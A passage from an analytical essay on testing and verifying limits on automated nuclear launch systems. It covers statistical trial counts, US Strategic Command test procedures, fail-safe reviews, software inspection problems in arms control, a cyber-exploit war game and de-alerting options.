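| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 minutes | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 8 hours | 82 years |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 5 weeks | 8,200 years |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | 11 months | 82,000 years |

Automation has an advantage in testing, because a computer could run three million simulated alarms in a few weeks and nobody could test a bunker crew that often. This advantage is smaller than it looks, for several reasons.

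Testers have to convert a failure rate per trial into a rate per year. If the system only had to judge serious false alarms, which came once a decade, a failure rate of 1 in a million would meet Saltini and Pan's ceiling. If it reassessed the situation every minute with the same failure rate each time, it would launch by mistake about once every two years.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the testers write 1,000 scenarios and run 3,000 small variations of each. If the system handles every variation of a scenario in the same way, they have run only 1,000 independent trials, enough to rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 330.

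The hardest problem is that simulated attacks and false alarms may not resemble real ones. A tester in 1978 would probably not have thought to simulate the sunlight and the faulty chip that caused later false alarms. If the simulator leaves out a fault, millions more trials won't reveal it. Experience with a real system is more realistic, but there is far too little of it. Perimeter has been in service for nearly 42 years without launching anything. Even if it had been active the whole time, the same formula would show only that its rate of mistaken launches was below about 1 in 14 per year.

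A system that never launched would pass all these tests, so the testers would also have to simulate real attacks. They would need only 299 successes in a row to show that it responded to at least 99% of the simulated attacks. They would also have to decide how the system should respond to each real attack that doesn't threaten the state's survival, such as one warhead on an airfield. Officials who disagreed about what survival means would disagree about whether the system had passed.

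Testers can do better than sampling if the trigger follows fixed rules. A trigger with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million input combinations, and a computer could check every one. This would prove that the rule works as written, but not that the sensor readings are correct. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) note that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable.

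Checking every combination becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. NORAD's Pathfinder software, which helps officers assess threats, combines data from more than 300 sensors. If each gave only a yes or a no, the number of combinations would have at least 91 digits. A model that learned from examples would also lack a written rule to check it against.

### What the American tests measure

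*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines how Strategic Command tests its nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation that Hayes directs, obtained the command's June 2020 testing instruction through a freedom of information request.

Under the instruction, the armed services estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and do everything needed to carry it out. Where possible, each test flight begins with a practice order. Twice a year, missile crews simulate a launch up to the point of firing, including turning their keys. The Air Force also grades the radio links between its flying command posts and the silos, rating a link satisfactory if it works 99% of the time and unacceptable if it works less than 96% of the time.

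These tests measure whether the weapons will always work when the president orders their use. Hayes points out that Strategic Command assumes a valid, properly issued order in its calculations. The calculations don't include an estimate of how often crews might carry out a mistaken or unauthorised order. Other, secret programmes may cover this. But a government that tested an automatic system in the same way would learn how reliably it fired, but not whether it would also fire when it shouldn't.

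Hayes finds gaps even in how Strategic Command measures reliability. It leaves out the crews' reliability when it calculates the chance that a weapon will reach its target. In Hayes's example, a missile works 90% of the time and its crew receives and carries out the order 85% of the time, so the true chance of success is 76.5%, not 90%. Censors removed the number of tests and the confidence levels, so outsiders can't judge whether the testing is adequate. The instruction also has no measures for AI, such as false alarm rates, although Strategic Command may have revised it since 2020.

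Hayes's most important argument comes from Ashton Carter, who studied the command system in the 1980s and later became defence secretary. During a nuclear war, the chance of getting a message through would change from minute to minute as antennas were lost, aircraft moved out of range and batteries ran down. Operators would improvise, and peacetime tests can't include much improvisation without weakening the controls that prevent unauthorised launches. This is a particular problem for a system like Perimeter, which is meant to act only in such conditions. Engineers can unplug the telephone lines for a test, but they can't reproduce a war in which lines fail and recover for unknown reasons.

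Hayes concludes that precise percentages could give commanders false confidence and make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. The warning about false confidence is well founded, but Hayes offers no evidence that such percentages have influenced a president. At least one commander knew the limits of his understanding. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, and added, "I really can't effectively explain that to you."

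### Fail-safe reviews

Reviewers can look for ways a mistaken launch could happen that engineers have not thought to test. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out regular fail-safe reviews of its weapons and the systems around them. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* lists examples of safeguards that reviewers would look at, such as coded locks, physical switches that prevent a detonation, and rules that prevent any one person from launching a weapon alone.

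Senator Sam Nunn, who later co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), initiated a US fail-safe review that reported in 1992. According to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, Nunn proposed in March 2020 that all nuclear-armed states hold one. Congress ordered a new US review in December 2021, and the reviewers finished in 2024. According to NTI, the new review aimed to find better safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken nuclear use, including use prompted by a false warning.

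The history of predelegation suggests that such reviews are worthwhile. The Furtherance orders, under which one accidental missile could have led to an all-out attack, stayed in force for years before officials proposed a change. Testing radios or missile crews would not have revealed the fault, because both would have worked as ordered. Finding it required someone to read the orders and work out what would happen if they were followed.

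A reviewer could treat an automatic system in the same way, by asking what would set it off, who could stop it, and whether a limited attack could trigger it. The reviewer's instructions would have to include the last question, because a review that looked only for accidental or unauthorised launches could miss one that followed an authorised rule after a real but limited attack.

AI makes reviews more useful but also harder. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (NTI, 2026) argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, and that these assumptions may no longer hold. Reviewers would also have to look beyond the launch system itself, because AI can make the information people rely on less reliable, as *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw,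 Williams and colleagues, 2025) warns.

NTI sees an advantage in a state being able to hold a review without negotiating with anyone. This makes reviews easier to start, but it also leaves rivals with no right to see the results. The American reviewers briefed Congress but not the Russian or Chinese governments. A foreign government could learn that a review had taken place without learning what it found or whether anyone acted on it.

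NTI has tried to spread the practice, and its *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* mentions workshops with experts and officials from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. In February 2026 the European Leadership Network (2026) published a call for the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to support fail-safe measures in a joint statement around that spring's treaty conference. The conference ended in May without an agreed document.

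### Counting missiles and inspecting software

Past arms control treaties limited things that rivals could count. Under New START, signed in 2010, the United States and Russia could each deploy no more than 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 missiles and bombers. Satellites could find the silos, submarines and airfields, and each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors at a missile base chose a missile, and their hosts opened its nose so that the inspectors could count the covered warheads without having to learn how they worked.

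Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend these limits mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear buildup. It also doubts that a treaty model designed for two superpowers can work for three.

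A rule about launch software would be much harder to check than the number of warheads. A silo takes a long time to build and stays where it is, but staff can copy software in seconds, so they could show inspectors one version and keep another for war. The survival limit might also depend on a single number in a settings file, such as how many nuclear explosions the system requires before it acts, and someone could change that number minutes after the inspectors left.

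The United States and Russia have already tried a limit of this kind. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. Neither country could check whether the other had complied, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreement may have improved relations, but it gave little protection against a deliberate launch.

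Inspectors could partly address the problem with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. They could record the hash of the approved software and check it again on a later visit. A match would show that the computer held the same program on both days, but not what it had been running in between or whether a second computer was also connected to the missiles. The inspectors would also have to study the program first to know what it did. If it contained a large AI model, they might not be able to predict how it would respond to a new situation, even with full access.

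Autonomy over where a weapon goes may be easier to limit than autonomy over whether to launch it, because autonomous navigation often requires a special vehicle. Inspectors could count Poseidons, or the submarines built to carry them. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as a practical early goal. They warn that the ban might have to cover every vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise evade it by calling its vehicles conventional. Inspectors would then have to check many more weapons, including some that navies and air forces use for ordinary missions.

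### What a rival might do with the details

A state has good reason to keep its launch software secret. As with Perimeter, a rival that knew the trigger conditions could plan around them, and one that found a flaw in the software might be able to disable the system.

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a war game with 580 players in 115 teams to study what people would do with such an advantage. Each team played the cabinet of a state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour. Some teams had a cyber exploit, a tool with a high chance of stopping the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Others learned that the neighbour had such a tool against them. The remaining teams had both conditions or neither.

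No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. In the more severe one, the neighbour had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. In that scenario, 21% of teams with only the exploit launched a nuclear attack, as did 11% of teams that had the exploit but were also vulnerable. No team without the exploit did.

These percentages represent very few teams, probably about six and three if the groups were of equal size, and Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a government would launch. The evidence that players wanted to use the exploit itself is stronger. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92% of those that were also vulnerable. Slightly over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.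 The players' overconfidence lends some support to Hayes's concern, although they overestimated their ability to attack a command system rather than the reliability of their own.

Knowing they were vulnerable made many players more cautious about using nuclear weapons. But some vulnerable teams gave launch authority to lower-level commanders or to machines. One team planned to announce that all its nuclear sites, including submarines, could retaliate on their own after a nuclear attack or if "we lose the war". The second condition goes far beyond threats to survival, since a state can lose a war over a border region and continue to exist. Another team told its commanders to launch nuclear weapons in response to a successful attack on the command system alone, much as North Korea's law provides.

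Inspection could therefore weaken the limit it was meant to confirm. A rival that found a flaw might become bolder, and the inspected state, knowing its rival had seen the software, might automate more of its forces and loosen the trigger. This might not happen, because the players received a ready-made exploit and inspectors might find nothing so useful. Schneider and colleagues recommend spreading nuclear command networks across more separate routes, so that attackers have less confidence in any one exploit. That would help whether or not states allowed inspections.

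### Evidence that a rival could see

A rival that can't examine the software needs other evidence that the limit holds. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the general principle of human control into operational safeguards. The main options differ in how much a rival would learn and how quickly a state could reverse them.

| Measure | What a rival would learn | How a state could evade it | Time needed to reverse it |
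|---|---|---|---|
| Public declaration | What rule the government says it follows | Interpret the wording loosely, or lie | None |
| Exchange on procedure | Who assesses a warning and who can cancel a launch | Describe only the peacetime procedure | Minutes |
| Crewed launch posts | That people are on duty who can launch | Keep a route that bypasses them | Minutes, if the bypass exists |
| Warheads stored apart from missiles | That those missiles can't deliver a nuclear strike at once | Hide extra warheads or exempt some forces | Hours to weeks |
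| Longer decision times | Little from a promise; more from a physical delay device | Keep some missiles without the device | None for a promise; perhaps hours for a device |

Declarations are the easiest to obtain and the least informative. President Johnson's public denial of predelegation in 1964 was false. Even an honest declaration can leave a government free to change course. Su and colleagues quote Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's rocket forces, as saying in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". That is reassuring about 2024 but doesn't commit Russia to anything in later years. Su and colleagues suggest that the UN Security Council could endorse national declarations, which would make breaking them more politically damaging but no easier to detect.

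Officials could reveal more by explaining their procedures in detail. A rival could compare the account with military exercises, intercepted messages and earlier explanations, which would make a false account harder to maintain. But even honest officials may be wrong about their own system, as the contradictory Soviet accounts of Perimeter show. Su and colleagues look to agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1972 and 1989 to prevent dangerous encounters between their forces. Those agreements covered conduct that a ship's captain could see, whereas nobody outside a command bunker can see whether its software follows an agreed procedure.

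Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI because companies have already published some of their testing standards. Governments could refer to those standards without revealing their own secret programmes. A state might announce, for example, that its system had passed three million trials under a published method. A rival would still have to take that state's word for the results and for whether the tested version was the one in use.

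Visitors to a crewed launch post could meet the officers and see the keys, but this would show only that people could launch the missiles, not that a launch required them. American flying command posts can bypass the local crews, and by Blair's account so can Perimeter's command missiles. A stricter design would require someone at each post to make a physical connection before a missile could fire. Inspectors could look for equipment that bypassed this connection, but the state would have no backup way to launch the missiles if an attack destroyed the posts.

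Storing warheads apart from missiles is the best-known form of de-alerting, or lengthening the time needed to launch. Inspectors could look inside a missile's nose cone, as they did under New START, and satellites could monitor the roads from the warhead store. Separate storage is the strongest de-alerting measure against a mistaken launch because no software can fire a warhead that is still in a bunker.

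Storing warheads apart from their missiles would not confirm that automatic launch was limited to threats to a state's survival. A rival would learn that automatic nuclear launch was impossible for the moment, but not what would trigger it after crews had loaded the warheads. A state that wanted automatic retaliation in an emergency would have to load them during a crisis. Its rival might see the convoys and conclude that an attack was coming, and each side would have a reason to finish loading first. Separate storage would also be unsuitable for submarines on patrol, which can't retaliate with warheads left ashore. A state with a few land-based missiles would give up the most, because an enemy could try to destroy the warhead store before crews could load the warheads.

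Even a small increase in decision time would be useful. A compulsory delay of one hour would have outlasted the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. A rival could not check whether leaders meant a promise to wait, but engineers could fit each missile with a device that held every launch order for an hour, and inspectors could seal the device so that any tampering would show.

A silo missile might not survive the hour's delay, so a government that feared losing its silos would probably refuse the device. The delay would pose little risk to a hidden submarine. But inspectors could check the seals on a submarine's device only before it left port and after it came back, so a crew that removed the device at sea could go undetected for months.
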